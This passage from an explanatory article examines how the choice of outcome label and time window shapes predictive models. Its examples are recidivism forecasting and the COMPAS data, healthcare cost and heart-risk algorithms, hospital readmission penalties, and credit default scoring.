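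More seriously, the employment and drug-test variables contained information that no parole officer could have had on the first day of year 2. Under the rules, these variables cover a person's whole time under supervision, or the time up to the new arrest for those who had one. Suppose two men each hold one job. One has a new arrest after 15 months, so his record shows 0.8 jobs per year. The other completes three years of supervision without an arrest, so his shows 0.33. A model can use this difference to identify the man with the arrest, even though both men had the same number of jobs.

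White, Rief and colleagues warn that "leaky" variables like these may look more important than they would be in practice. When one team tried to split some of the ratios into their parts, it found that the denominator of jobs per year, time under supervision, was itself an important predictor in years 2 and 3. This is a further reason for suspicion, because time under supervision stops at the arrest for anyone with a new arrest.

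Finally, the percentages come from 8 to 11 teams, so 70 per cent is seven teams, and they used different models and measures of importance. A better test would use only facts known at release and change only the label, keeping the same people. The Florida study came closer to this. It found that prior felonies became a weaker predictor as the window lengthened, but nearly all the changes it found were small. Its windows all started at release, so the 24-month label still contained the first-year offences, which would have partly hidden a sharper change confined to the second year.

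### Why a falling error can mislead

The contest measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for an arrest, 0 for none), so lower scores are better. In *The NIJ Recidivism Forecasting Challenge*, White, Applegarth and colleagues (2022) report from the falling scores that accuracy improved from year to year, but much of that fall came from the base rate.

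Suppose a forecaster knows nothing about individuals and predicts the base rate p for everyone. The squared error is (1 − p)² for the share p who are arrested and p² for the rest, so the average is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p). This average is largest when p is 50% and shrinks as arrests become rarer than that. The table gives the results for men.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
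| Men with a new arrest, test data | 31.2% | 25.1% | 20.7% |
| Brier score, men's average rate for everyone | 0.2146 | 0.1881 | 0.1639 |
| Brier score, best entry | 0.1900 | 0.1542 | 0.1463 |
| Reduction in error by the best entry | 11% | 18% | 11% |

In year 3, an uninformed forecast, which gives every man the same probability, had a better Brier score than the best entry of year 1. The last row therefore compares each winner with the uninformed forecast for the same year. On this measure, the best entry improved in year 2 and returned to its year 1 level in year 3. The gain in year 2 may be partly due to the leaky variables, which first became available that year.

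Forecasting seems to get steadily better when the comparison is a coin flip, which scores 0.25 whatever the base rate. Against that baseline, the best entry's reduction in error rises from 24% to 38% to 41%. White, Applegarth and colleagues point out that even their simplest models beat the coin flip by more each year because the rate of recidivism fell.

Rarer events also affected the contest's measure of fairness, which penalised entries for a difference between Black and white people's false positive rates. A prediction counted as positive if the probability was above 50%. A forecast that gives everyone the average rate never reaches 50%, so it has no false positives and no penalty, although it is useless for choosing between people. For women, 47 of 57 entries received a penalty in year 1 but only 28 of 54 in year 3. Women's arrest rates were lower in year 3, which may have left fewer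 predictions above 50%. An agency that switched to a label with a lower base rate could see the same apparent improvement without treating anyone more fairly.

### The error in the COMPAS data

A mistake in handling the follow-up window affected what may be the most widely used dataset in algorithmic fairness research. In 2016 ProPublica published data on defendants whom officials in Broward County, Florida, had assessed with COMPAS in 2013 and 2014. The criminal records ran to the end of March 2016, so only defendants assessed by 1 April 2014 had a full two years of follow-up.

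ProPublica applied this cut-off to defendants with no new arrest but not to those who had one. Barenstein found that the two-year data therefore wrongly included 998 recidivists. Removing them reduces the dataset from 7,214 people to 6,216, and the two-year recidivism rate from 45.1% to 36.2%.

The error mattered because the dataset was at the centre of a dispute about race. ProPublica had argued that COMPAS was biased because Black defendants had a higher false positive rate than white defendants. Northpointe, which developed the tool, replied with measures such as positive predictive value, which was similar for both groups. The table shows how the correction affects each measure, counting a medium or high COMPAS rating as a positive prediction. The false negative rate is the share of people with a new arrest whom the tool had rated low risk.

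| Measure | Black, original | Black, corrected | White, original | White, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-year recidivism rate | 51% | 43% | 39% | 30% |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 44.8% | 23.5% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 27.9% | 47.7% | 48.8% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 55% | 59% | 49% |

The false positive rate could not change, because it is calculated only among people with no new arrest, and the error added none. The false negative rate could have changed but hardly did. Of the 998 extra recidivists, 62% had a medium or high rating, against 63% of the recidivists who belonged in the data. This was partly luck, because the extra people had all been assessed less than two years before the records ended, so their arrests tended to come sooner after assessment. If COMPAS had been better at identifying people who reoffend quickly, the error would have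 made its false negative rate look too low.

Positive predictive value fell because it compares recidivists with non-recidivists who had the same rating, and the original data contained too many recidivists. Across all defendants in the data, including those of other races, it fell from 61% to 52%, so almost half of the defendants whom COMPAS rated medium or high risk had no new arrest within two years.

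ProPublica's main finding therefore still holds after the correction. Northpointe's reply becomes slightly weaker, since the gap in positive predictive value between Black and white defendants grows from about 4 percentage points to about 6. A new model trained on the faulty data would probably have ranked people in much the same order but overestimated their risks. Barenstein thinks Northpointe probably did not make the same mistake when it built COMPAS.

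### When a feature improves the wrong prediction

Correcting the window gives an accurate two-year arrest rate, but an arrest is still a proxy for crime. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel argue in the paper on label bias discussed earlier that more data can make this problem worse. Their rule is to leave out a feature if, given the other features in the model, its correlation with the proxy has the opposite sign from its correlation with the target.

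To put numbers on the example of the heavily policed neighbourhood, suppose two men have two past arrests each. Police make an arrest for 10% of offences in the first man's neighbourhood and for 25% in the second man's, which has many more patrols. Two arrests therefore suggest about 20 past offences for the first man and 8 for the second. Suppose the first man commits four offences over the next year and the second commits two.

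The first man's chance of at least one arrest is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%. The second man's is 1 − 0.75², or 44%. A model that knows only their past arrests gives them the same score. Adding the neighbourhood makes the model rank the second man higher, which matches his risk of arrest but not how often he offends. A longer window doesn't correct this ranking. If both men continue at the same rate for two years, their chances of an arrest are 57% and 68%, so the second man still has the higher score despite offending half as often.

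The algebra is short for a linear model. Let u be the part of the new feature that the existing features cannot predict. Let a be the slope of arrests on u, and c the slope of crime on u. A model trained on arrests adds a × u to each person's score when it gains the feature. The average squared error then changes by

- −a² Var(u) for predictions of arrest;
- a(a − 2c) Var(u) for predictions of crime.

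The first expression is never positive, so with enough data the feature always appears to help or do no harm when the developer tests the model on arrests. The second is positive whenever a and c have opposite signs, as they do for the two men. It is also positive when the signs agree but a is more than twice the size of c, because the model then moves the score in the right direction but much too far.

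The answer could be different if the second man's neighbourhood led people to offend more. If he committed five offences in the coming year instead of two, he would have both the higher risk of arrest and the higher rate of offending, and information about his neighbourhood would help the model rank him first. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues expect a feature to cause harm mainly when it is only weakly related to crime but directly affects who gets arrested. Location often seems to fit that description, but past arrests are less likely to, because someone with more of them has usually also committed more offences.

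Applying the rule is difficult because c depends on crimes that nobody recorded. The Florida data at least show that a feature's sign can differ between stages of the justice system. A larger Hispanic share of the neighbourhood's population predicted more referrals but fewer adjudications, given the neighbourhood's total population and its Black share. The Hispanic share's relationship with offending cannot have the same sign as both. A developer who finds such a reversal has good reason to look for outside evidence, such as surveys that ask people about their own offending, before using the feature.

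### Arrests for violent offences

Defenders of arrest data often say that the problem is smaller for violent crime. Police mostly discover drug possession by searching people, so possession arrests depend heavily on where they patrol and whom they stop. Robberies and assaults have victims, who can report them wherever they happen and may describe the offender. If a violent offence is about equally likely to lead to an arrest in every neighbourhood, people with more arrests for violent crime will generally have committed more of it, and the signs of a and c should agree.

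Offence type changes what a model learns. Siennick and colleagues found a significant difference in a predictor's strength in 57% of comparisons between violent, property and drug offences, but in only 19% of comparisons between time windows. Being Black predicted more adjudications or convictions for violence and fewer for drugs. These figures don't show whether behaviour or enforcement explains these differences, but they do show that a label for "any offence" mixes events with quite different predictors.

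*On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) also provides direct evidence that arrests are an uneven measure of violent offending. The study used violent incidents recorded by police in 16 US states between 2007 and 2016 to compare how often incidents with Black and white offenders led to an arrest. Both the size and the direction of the racial difference depended on the characteristics of the crime, and arrest rates varied widely between places and types of offence. Police records leave out unreported crimes, so the study could not measure any bias that arises before the police hear of an offence.

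Restricting the label to violence also leaves fewer positive cases to train on. In Florida, 5.5% of spells led to an adjudication or conviction for a violent offence within 12 months, compared with 20.7% for any offence. At that rate, a sample the size of Oregon's would contain about 150 positive cases, which is few for a model with many predictors. An agency could lengthen the window to collect more, but it would then have to train on older cases.

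## Cost, illness and time frame in healthcare models

Recidivism researchers rarely have a record of actual crime to compare with arrests. Hospital records make this kind of comparison easier, because one patient's records may include bills, diagnoses and blood tests. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) used all three in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* to work out what a widely used commercial algorithm had learned from its label.

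### Cost as a stand-in for illness

US health systems and insurers used the algorithm to choose patients for care management programmes, which give people with complex illnesses extra appointments and dedicated nurses. Its inputs, taken from one year of insurance claims, included age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and costs, but not race. Its label was the patient's total medical cost in the following year. At the hospital in the study, patients above the 97th percentile of scores qualified for the programme automatically. For patients above the 55th percentile, the hospital asked their doctors to consider enrolling them.

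The data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients between 2013 and 2015. At every score, the two groups later had roughly the same costs. In the top 5% of scores, costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But Black patients at the 97th percentile had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. They also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same scores.

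Both findings can be true because less was spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. On average, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Suppose each condition costs $2,500 a year to treat in white patients and $2,000 in Black patients. A white patient with four conditions and a Black patient with five both cost $10,000, so an accurate model of cost gives them the same score. Leaving race out of the model does not prevent this, because last year's costs already reflect the lower spending.

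Everyone in the study had insurance, so a lack of it cannot explain the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty makes it harder to get to a doctor, and that distrust and doctors' biases also reduce the care Black patients receive. The spending fits this explanation, since Black patients had lower costs for surgery and specialists and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

The researchers estimated the effect on enrolment by simulating a programme without the health gap. They replaced healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of those who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%. A better label would probably achieve less, because the simulation used the illnesses patients turned out to have, which are unknown when a model makes its predictions. The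 simulation also brought in only Black patients, although some white patients below the threshold may have been sicker than those above it.

### Three labels with the same window

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models on the hospital's data, changing only the label. One predicted total cost, one predicted avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and one predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up. The table describes the patients at or above the 97th percentile of each model's scores, in data held back from training. Black patients made up 11.9% of the full sample.

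| Label used in training | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the Black share of the highest-risk group. Conventional accuracy measures would not have made this obvious. The models trained on these two labels found almost the same share of avoidable costs, so a developer who compared them only on that measure would have thought them interchangeable.

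Like the diabetes label, the chronic conditions label still understates Black patients' needs if their illnesses more often go undiagnosed.

Doctors' judgement corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, and picking patients at random from those with the same scores would have given 18.3%. Picking the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score would have given 26.9%.

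All three labels covered one year, so the experiment shows how much the choice of event matters but doesn't estimate the effect of the window's length. A longer window would not remove the bias in the cost label. If the yearly shortfall stayed at $1,801, a Black patient would cost about $5,400 less over three years than an equally ill white patient. A longer window might change the chronic conditions label more. A 45-year-old with poorly controlled diabetes may have an uneventful year and then lose kidney function a decade later, and none of the three labels would reflect that harm.

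These results describe the algorithm as it was in the mid-2010s. Its manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. A new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758. In 2019 the researchers and the manufacturer were still working to add such improvements to a later version, so the original percentages are not evidence about products in use in 2026.

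### Heart risk over 10 and 30 years

Preventive cardiology shows the role of the time window more directly, because US doctors now use two windows for the same event. The PREVENT equations, which the American Heart Association introduced in 2023, estimate a person's risk of a heart attack or stroke from factors such as age, blood pressure, cholesterol, smoking and kidney function. They give a 10-year risk for people aged 30 to 79 and a 30-year risk for people aged 30 to 59.

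*Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians* (Khan and Eaton, 2026) explains how the current US cholesterol guideline uses 10-year and 30-year risk to decide who should take statins, which lower cholesterol. The guideline recommends a statin at a 10-year risk of 5% or more and calls one reasonable at 3% to 5%. Below 3%, a statin is reasonable for some people aged 30 to 59 if their 30-year risk is at least 10%, or if their LDL cholesterol, the kind that builds up in arteries, is 160 to 189 mg/dL.

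In *The Heart of Prevention*, Khan (2026) works through the case of a 39-year-old man with obesity, raised blood pressure and a total cholesterol of 220 mg/dL. We can compare him with a hypothetical 72-year-old man who has a constant yearly hazard of 0.9% for a first heart attack or stroke and 6% for death from another cause. The formula for competing events gives the risks in the second column. The 30-year figure is only illustrative, since PREVENT doesn't give 30-year risks at age 72.

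| | Man of 39 | Man of 72 |
|---|---|---|
| 10-year risk | 1.7% | 6.5% |
| 30-year risk | 11.8% | 11.4% |
| Qualifies for a statin on 10-year risk | no | yes |
| Qualifies under the 2026 guideline | yes, on 30-year risk | yes, on 10-year risk |

With the longer window, the younger man may also get treatment, and the older man's position is unchanged. But if a clinic had to choose between them for one place on a prevention programme, a 10-year label would favour the older man and a 30-year label would favour the younger. The older man's hazard counts for less over 30 years because he will probably die of something else in that time.

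The argument for treating the younger man now is that cholesterol damage to arteries builds up over time, so waiting until his 10-year risk is high would lose years of prevention. But about 88 in 100 men like him would have no heart attack or stroke in the next 30 years, and if treated, some of them would take a daily drug for decades without benefiting. The prediction helps in deciding whether to treat him, but someone still has to judge how much a distant heart attack should count.

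Many people are in his position. According to the American College of Cardiology's *Long-Term ASCVD Risk Drives Expanded Statin Eligibility By 2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline* (2026), 16 million US adults aged 30 to 59 have a 30-year risk of at least 10% despite a 10-year risk below 3%. Only 8 million in that age group have a 10-year risk of at least 3%. Among adults without heart disease or stroke who were not already taking a cholesterol drug, the new guideline raised the share eligible for a statin from 26% under the 2018 guideline to 41%, adding nearly 25 million people. The 30-year rule was the largest cause of the increase, although the new guideline also changed the risk equations and the 10-year thresholds.

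Older people remain much more likely to qualify. HealthDay's *87.5 Million U.S. Adults Now Eligible for Statins Under New Guidelines* gives a separate estimate that over 93% of people in their seventies are eligible, compared with 11% of people in their thirties. Europe still relies mainly on the shorter horizon, as *The 2026 ACC/AHA Dyslipidemia Guideline* (2026) points out, so the 39-year-old might get different advice there.

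Even in the United States, the horizon depends on the treatment. For blood pressure drugs, the 2025 guideline uses only the 10-year risk of heart attack, stroke or heart failure. It recommends that people with a systolic pressure (the upper reading) of at least 130 start medication straight away if that risk is 7.5% or more, or if they have diabetes or kidney disease. Others first spend three to six months trying to lower their blood pressure by changing their habits. Khan's plan for the 39-year-old is to start a statin and measure his blood pressure again in three to six months.

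The 30-year figure has less evidence behind it than its decimal place suggests. *Cardiovascular Risk Assessment and Lipid-Lowering Therapy Recommendations in Primary Prevention* gives the average follow-up in the data used to build PREVENT as 4.8 years, and few of those 3.3 million people can have been followed for close to 30. A 30-year estimate therefore has to combine evidence from people of different ages, and it will be wrong if today's 39-year-olds face different risks at 65 than the 65-year-olds in the data did. Better drugs would make the estimate too high, and rising obesity could make it too low.

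### Predicting death within a year

Some decisions need a much shorter window. The label for the palliative care model described earlier covers deaths no more than 12 months ahead. A hospital could also use one-year mortality predictions to prompt advance care planning, in which patients record the treatment they would want if they became unable to decide for themselves.

The one-year mortality label suits advance care planning less well. A woman with early dementia may live another eight years but lose the ability to make decisions about her care within two. An accurate model gives her a low score, even though she needs to discuss her wishes soon. Loss of decision-making ability within two years would be a better label for her, but hospitals record it much less reliably than death.

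A prediction that someone will die within a year is a reason for offering palliative care and against starting a statin. The American Heart Association says that starting a statin may be reasonable for people aged 75 and over if they are likely to live at least 2.5 years.

A high predicted risk of death is not, by itself, a reason to stop treatment. Two patients may each have a 60% risk of dying within a year, one from an incurable cancer and the other from heart failure that a better combination of drugs would control. The label records both deaths as the same event, so the score cannot show which death doctors could prevent.

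### When treatment changes the label

A label records what happened to patients under the care they received. Suppose that, without treatment, 12% of the patients in one group and 8% of those in another would have a heart attack within ten years. Doctors recognise the first group's higher risk and give 90% of them a drug that halves it, but they give the drug to only 10% of the second group. The recorded rates are then 6.6% and 7.6%. A model trained on these records ranks the first group as safer, which is correct as long as doctors keep treating them. If doctors withheld the drug from the first group because of its low score, its rate would rise to 12% and the score would be wrong.

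PREVENT shows signs of this problem. *PREVENT and PCE Models for Estimating ASCVD Risk Stratified by Statin Exposure* (2025) followed 193,885 adults in one health system from 2013 to 2023, none of whom had diabetes or known artery disease at the start.

| 10-year risk estimated by PREVENT | Observed risk, everyone | Observed risk, people who took no statin during follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| 5% to under 7.5% | 5.2% | 8.2% |
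| 7.5% to under 10% | 8.1% | 13.5% |

The equations predicted risk accurately for the whole population but underestimated it for people who took no statin. Their inputs include whether someone takes a statin at the start, but cannot include one that a doctor prescribes later, such as in year three. Doctors use the predictions to decide whether to prescribe a statin, so they need to know the risk without one.

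The older Pooled Cohort Equations had the opposite pattern. They overestimated risk in the whole population but were more accurate for people not taking statins. The two sets of equations ranked patients about equally well, with a concordance of 0.723 for PREVENT and 0.725 for the Pooled Cohort Equations.

The gap between the last two columns does not measure the effect of statins, because the study grouped people by what they did after the prediction date. Someone who had a heart attack in year two, before being offered a statin, might count as untreated, which would inflate the untreated group's risk. But doctors tend to prescribe statins to people at higher risk, which would make the untreated group look healthier.

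Longer windows probably make the problem worse, since they give doctors more time to start treatment. Even with a one-year window, Obermeyer and colleagues had to check that the care management programme had not itself made patients much healthier during that year. If it had, patients with high scores might have looked well because the programme had helped them.

### Estimating the risk without treatment

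The usual correction is to change the quantity the model estimates. Let Y⁰ be the outcome a patient would have had without treatment. An ordinary model estimates P(Y = 1 | x), the risk under whatever care similar patients received. A doctor deciding whether to start treatment needs P(Y⁰ = 1 | x), which statisticians call a counterfactual risk. Y⁰ can be observed only in untreated patients.

Training on untreated people alone can make the estimate worse. Suppose 1,000 people look identical to the model, but half have calcium deposits in their heart arteries, which their doctors have seen on a scan. Without treatment, 16% of those with deposits and 4% of the others would have a heart attack, so the true average risk is 10%. Doctors treat 80% of the people with deposits and 20% of the others, using a drug that cuts the risk by a quarter.

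| Training data | Heart attacks | Estimated risk |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 83 of 1,000 | 8.3% |
| Untreated people only | 32 of 500 | 6.4% |
| Untreated people, weighted | 100 of 1,000 | 10% |

The second estimate is too low because most of the untreated people have no deposits. The weighted estimate restores the original mix of people with and without deposits. Only one in five people with deposits went untreated, so each of those 100 untreated people counts five times. Four in five people without deposits went untreated, so each of those 400 counts 1.25 times. The same method corrects for people who drop out of a study. If treatment can start at any point in the window, the developer stops following each patient when their treatment starts and recalculates the weights over time.

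The error matters because the expected benefit of a drug is roughly the untreated risk multiplied by the share of that risk it removes. At a true risk of 10%, a drug that removes a quarter of it prevents 2.5 heart attacks per 100 people. A doctor using the 6.4% estimate would expect the drug to prevent only 1.6, and might decide that the side effects outweigh the benefit.

The correction works only if the data include everything that influences both the doctor's choice and the outcome. In the example, the developer can calculate the weights only if the scan results are in the records. If a doctor prescribed a drug because a patient looked unwell and never wrote that down, the estimate would still be biased, and the developer couldn't detect the bias from the data.

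The data must also include untreated patients of each kind. The 2026 guideline recommends a statin for anyone with LDL cholesterol of 190 mg/dL or more, whatever their estimated risk. If every doctor followed it, there would be no recent data on untreated patients at that level. Finally, "untreated" has to mean the same thing in the data as in the decision. The outcomes of people who refuse a statin and take up running do not show what would happen to people who neither take a statin nor start running.

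### Hospitals judged at 30 days

The window affects what a model learns. When a payment depends on the measure, people also have a reason to change what gets counted. Since October 2012, Medicare, the US public insurance scheme for older people, has penalised hospitals if too many patients return within 30 days of discharge. The penalties first covered heart attack, heart failure and pneumonia. According to Penn LDI's *Did the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program Increase or Decrease Mortality?*, one extra readmission could cost a hospital five to six times Medicare's average payment of about $10,000 for a stay.

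A hospital can reduce readmissions by giving better care, but also by treating returning patients in the emergency department or keeping them for observation without admitting them, since neither counts as a readmission. Pyakuryal, Pudasainee and colleagues (2025), in *Emergency Department and Observation Revisits and the Hospital Readmission Reduction Program*, found that these visits made up 27% of 11,633 returns within 30 days at one Wisconsin hospital network. The readmission measure leaves out these visits, though many of the patients may not have needed admission.

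*Impacts of Performance Pay for Hospitals* (Gupta, 2021) provides better evidence that hospitals responded deliberately, because it compares hospitals that the penalty affected more and less strongly. Better care explained about half of the decrease in readmissions, and hospitals' choices about which returning patients to admit explained the rest. Deaths after heart attacks also fell.

A patient who dies at home 12 days after discharge is not counted as a readmission, so the most serious concern was that hospitals were turning away people who needed admission. *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality Among Medicare Beneficiaries* (Wadhera, Maddox and colleagues, 2018) examined 8.3 million hospital stays across four periods. The table shows how the rate of death within 30 days of discharge changed from each period to the next, in percentage points.

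| | Before the programme | After its announcement | After penalties began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | +0.27 | +0.49 | +0.52 |
| Pneumonia | +0.04 | +0.26 | +0.44 |

Most of the additional deaths were among patients who had not been readmitted, which is consistent with the worry about refused admissions. Deaths after heart attacks, however, fell after the announcement.

*Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality* (Khera, Dharmarajan and colleagues, 2018) used similar Medicare data but looked for changes in the monthly trend. It found no significant change in deaths after discharge for any of the three conditions, either when the government announced the programme or when penalties began. Deaths after heart failure had already been rising since 2007. The estimated monthly rise increased from 0.004 to 0.010 percentage points after the announcement, but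 chance could explain the difference. For pneumonia, the estimated trend went slightly down after the announcement, which conflicts more clearly with the finding of harm.

Part of the disagreement comes from when the window starts. If a hospital keeps more very ill patients alive until discharge, some of them will die in the following weeks, and deaths after discharge will rise even if total deaths do not. In Khera and colleagues' unadjusted figures for heart failure, deaths after discharge rose from 7.4% to 9.2% between 2006 and 2014, while deaths in hospital fell from 4.3% to 3.5%. Counting both, mortality rose from 12.7% to 13.6%, about half the increase in deaths after discharge. Admitted patients also became sicker over those years.

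Wadhera and colleagues found no significant increase in deaths within 45 days of admission, including deaths in hospital, after penalties began. Gupta's analysis for Penn LDI also included deaths in hospital, and compared hospitals at higher risk of penalties with those at lower risk. It found no meaningful effect on deaths from heart failure or pneumonia, and a fall of 1.3 percentage points in deaths within a year of a heart attack. Huckfeldt, Escarce and colleagues (2019), in *Thirty-Day Postdischarge Mortality Among Black and White Patients 65 Years and Older*, again found rising mortality among white patients with heart failure, but stable mortality for pneumonia. The evidence that the programme increased deaths is therefore weak, especially for pneumonia. There is stronger evidence that hospitals changed whom they admitted.

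Surgeons face a different 30-day measure, the share of patients who die within 30 days of an operation. Hospitals could manipulate it by keeping dying patients on life support until day 31. Maxwell, Wong and colleagues (2014) studied 595,089 US admissions for major heart surgery and found an abrupt rise in the daily risk of death in hospital around day 30, with no obvious medical cause. But the confidence interval for its timing was day 20 to day 35, and a rise that began on day 20 would make hospitals look worse on the measure. *Using a National Representative Sample to Evaluate the Integrity of the 30-Day Surgical Mortality Metric* (2019) tested 158 hospitals separately and found no significant change in mortality on days 31 to 35 at any hospital. Its combined survival curve, for 1.7 million patients, also showed no sudden drop around day 30.

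## Default windows in credit models

Lenders mostly choose their own time windows, whereas Medicare set the 30-day window for hospitals. Lenders have to choose the event to predict and the window together, because a missed payment takes months to become a serious default.

### What counts as a bad loan

Credit modellers label past loans good or bad and train a model to predict which new loans will turn out bad. ListenData's *observation and performance window* (2016), a tutorial for analysts, gives the usual definition of bad as 90 or more days past due, or about three monthly payments missed in a row, within the next 12 to 24 months. The earliest definitions were simpler. *A Markov Chain approach to determine the optimal performance period* (2011) gives the example of a customer who is 30 days past due at any point in the next six months.

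One reason to wait 90 days is that many people who miss a payment soon catch up. Suppose 70% of borrowers who are 30 days late catch up, but only 15% of those who are 90 days late do. A 30-day label would then mostly record people who were briefly short of money. *Simulation-based optimisation of the timing of loan recovery across different portfolios* (2020) suggests that default definitions began as attempts to find a "point of no return".

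A stricter definition of default, one that requires three months of missed payments, needs a longer window. With a six-month window, the label counts only the borrowers who stop paying in roughly the first three months.

The most widely used US credit scores predict whether someone will be 90 days behind on any debt in the next two years, according to *Predicting Consumer Default* (Albanesi and Vamossy, 2021). A person who always pays the mortgage but ignores a credit card bill for three months therefore counts as a default. FICO's *Research into Scoring More Consumers, Part 2* explains that the company takes two snapshots of each credit file, 24 months apart, and uses the first for the model's inputs and the second for the label. People with no repayments to judge between the two dates get no label, so the model learns nothing from them.

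This label also covers people who are already in default when the window opens. In Albanesi and Vamossy's sample, 34% of people had a positive label. The rate was 22% among those who started less than 90 days behind and 93% among those who started in default. These figures imply that about 16% of the sample started in default and that this group accounted for about 45% of the positive labels. A model whose only input was whether someone was already in default would have an AUC of about 0.71. Conventional credit scores had an AUC of 0.82 and the researchers' own model 0.93, but part of each figure comes from identifying people who were already in default.

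Any dividing line between good and bad borrowers is partly arbitrary, because creditworthiness is a spectrum, as Open Risk Manual's *Good-Bad Definition* notes. The statistician David Hand argued in 2001 that this arbitrariness makes it questionable to keep improving models of a given default label. Most credit scoring researchers have nevertheless treated the label as fixed and worked on the model.

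### Waiting for a cohort to mature

A lender can find out how long bad loans take to appear by following a cohort, such as all the loans it made in one quarter. Analysts call this vintage analysis. Suppose that of 1,000 loans, 10 have gone bad by month 6, 30 by month 12, 42 by month 18, 47 by month 24 and 48 by month 30. A 12-month label would count 18 of the 48 bad loans as good, and a 24-month label only one. ListenData recommends choosing the window at which the rate stabilises, which in this example is about 24 months.

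The method works because default risk typically rises steeply early in a loan's life and then falls, as *Exploring different subtypes of recurrent event Cox-regression models* (2025) describes. But a flat curve shows only that few new defaults are appearing under current conditions, and it could rise again in a recession after the lender has fixed its window. The curve also counts every bad loan equally, so if the one late defaulter in the example had borrowed a very large sum, a 24-month label would miss much of the lender's loss.

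### Tests of window length

In 2013, Kennedy, Mac Namee and colleagues used seven years of Irish market data to test how the outcome window affects behavioural scoring, in which a lender estimates an existing customer's risk of default from their payment history. Logistic regression became significantly less accurate when the window extended beyond six months. But seasonal effects made default rates volatile in short windows, according to the summary of the study in *A procedure for loss-optimising default definitions across simulated credit risk scenarios* (2019).

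This does not make six months the best choice, because near events are usually easier to predict than distant ones, and a model with a one-month label might look better still. A lender making three-year loans needs to know which label better identifies the borrowers who repay over three years, so it would have to test the six-month and 12-month models against the same three-year outcome.

Kennedy and colleagues also compared two ways of recording default. An account can be labeled bad (1) if it is in default at the end of the window, or if it was in default at any time during the window. The "any time" label was easier to predict. A borrower who is 90 days behind in month 5 and catches up by month 8 has a 12-month label of 0 under the first definition and 1 under the second. The same borrower's 6-month label is 1 under the end-of-window definition, so this label, unlike those in earlier sections,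 can change from 1 to 0 as the window lengthens.

In a newer test on mortgages, longer windows were also harder to predict. *Semi-structured multi-state delinquency model for mortgage default* (2026) predicts how borrowers move between stages of arrears, and measures ranking with a version of AUC for more than two outcomes. Its simpler model scored 0.741 for the period from month 6 to month 12, and 0.708 for month 6 to month 18. A more complex model scored 0.753 and 0.715, so the length of the window made more difference than the choice of model.

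In *Validation of corporate probability of default models considering alternative use cases*, Jacobs (2022) seems to find the opposite for large North American companies. Models with a three-year horizon did better than one-year models on data outside the training sample. But the one-year models used macroeconomic variables and the three-year models used only the companies' financial figures, so the horizon may not explain the difference.

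### Recent loans and old loans

Bennett (2005), in *Under-exposed*, points out that a sample old enough for a 24-month label may no longer represent current applicants, and that a new lender needs a model of its own customers as soon as possible. Bennett also considers counting borrowers as bad when they are two payments behind instead of three, to get enough bad loans from a younger sample. This saves time by changing the event the model predicts, so more of the "bad" borrowers will be people who would have recovered.

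Monthly hazard models, such as Lee and Lee's mortgage scorecard described earlier, can use old and new loans together. Freddie Mac, a company that buys mortgages from US lenders, publishes the payment histories these models need. In data that end in September 2024, a loan made in January 2019 has 68 months of history and one made in December 2021 has 33. A 36-month label would exclude the newer loan, but a hazard model can use all 33 of its months.

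Suppose 2% of a lender's older loans defaulted in their first year, and 3% of the rest defaulted in their second. Its newest loans have only one year of history, in which 4% defaulted. A model trained on 24-month labels can use only the older loans, so it estimates a two-year default risk of 1 − 0.98 × 0.97, or 4.9%. A hazard model can combine the newest loans' first-year default rate with the older loans' second-year rate, which gives 1 − 0.96 × 0.97, or 6.9%.

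The second estimate may still be too low, because nobody has yet observed the new loans' second year. If these loans are twice as risky in that year too, their true 24-month risk is 1 − 0.96 × 0.94, or 9.8%.

### Twelve months or the whole loan

A bank may need a longer forecast for its accounts than for its lending decisions. Under IFRS 9, an international accounting standard, banks set money aside for the losses they expect on loans. For each loan, this provision covers defaults in the next 12 months, or over the loan's remaining life if its risk has risen significantly since the bank made it.

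The table shows two imaginary five-year loans. The percentages are the chances, as of today, that the borrower will default in each year.

| Year | Loss if the borrower defaults | Chance of default, car loan | Chance of default, personal loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5,000 | 1% | 3% |
| 2 | $4,000 | 3% | 1% |
| 3 | $3,000 | 3% | 0.5% |
| 4 | $2,000 | 2% | 0.3% |
| 5 | $1,000 | 1% | 0.2% |
| Expected loss, 12 months | | $50 | $150 |
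| Expected loss, lifetime | | $310 | $213 |

The personal loan needs three times the car loan's provision over 12 months, but the car loan needs more over its lifetime. If the car loan's risk increased significantly, its provision would rise from about $50 to more than $310, mostly to cover defaults that a 12-month model was not trained to predict.

Deciding when risk has risen significantly requires another label with its own window. *Defining and comparing SICR-events for classifying impaired loans under IFRS 9* (2023) tests several such labels on South African mortgages, including some with outcome periods longer than the usual 12 months.

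### Three borrowers, three labels

Lenders care about default because it costs them money, but defaults and losses don't always coincide. Suppose three people each borrow $10,000 at 2% interest a month and agree to repay it in monthly payments of $288 over five years.

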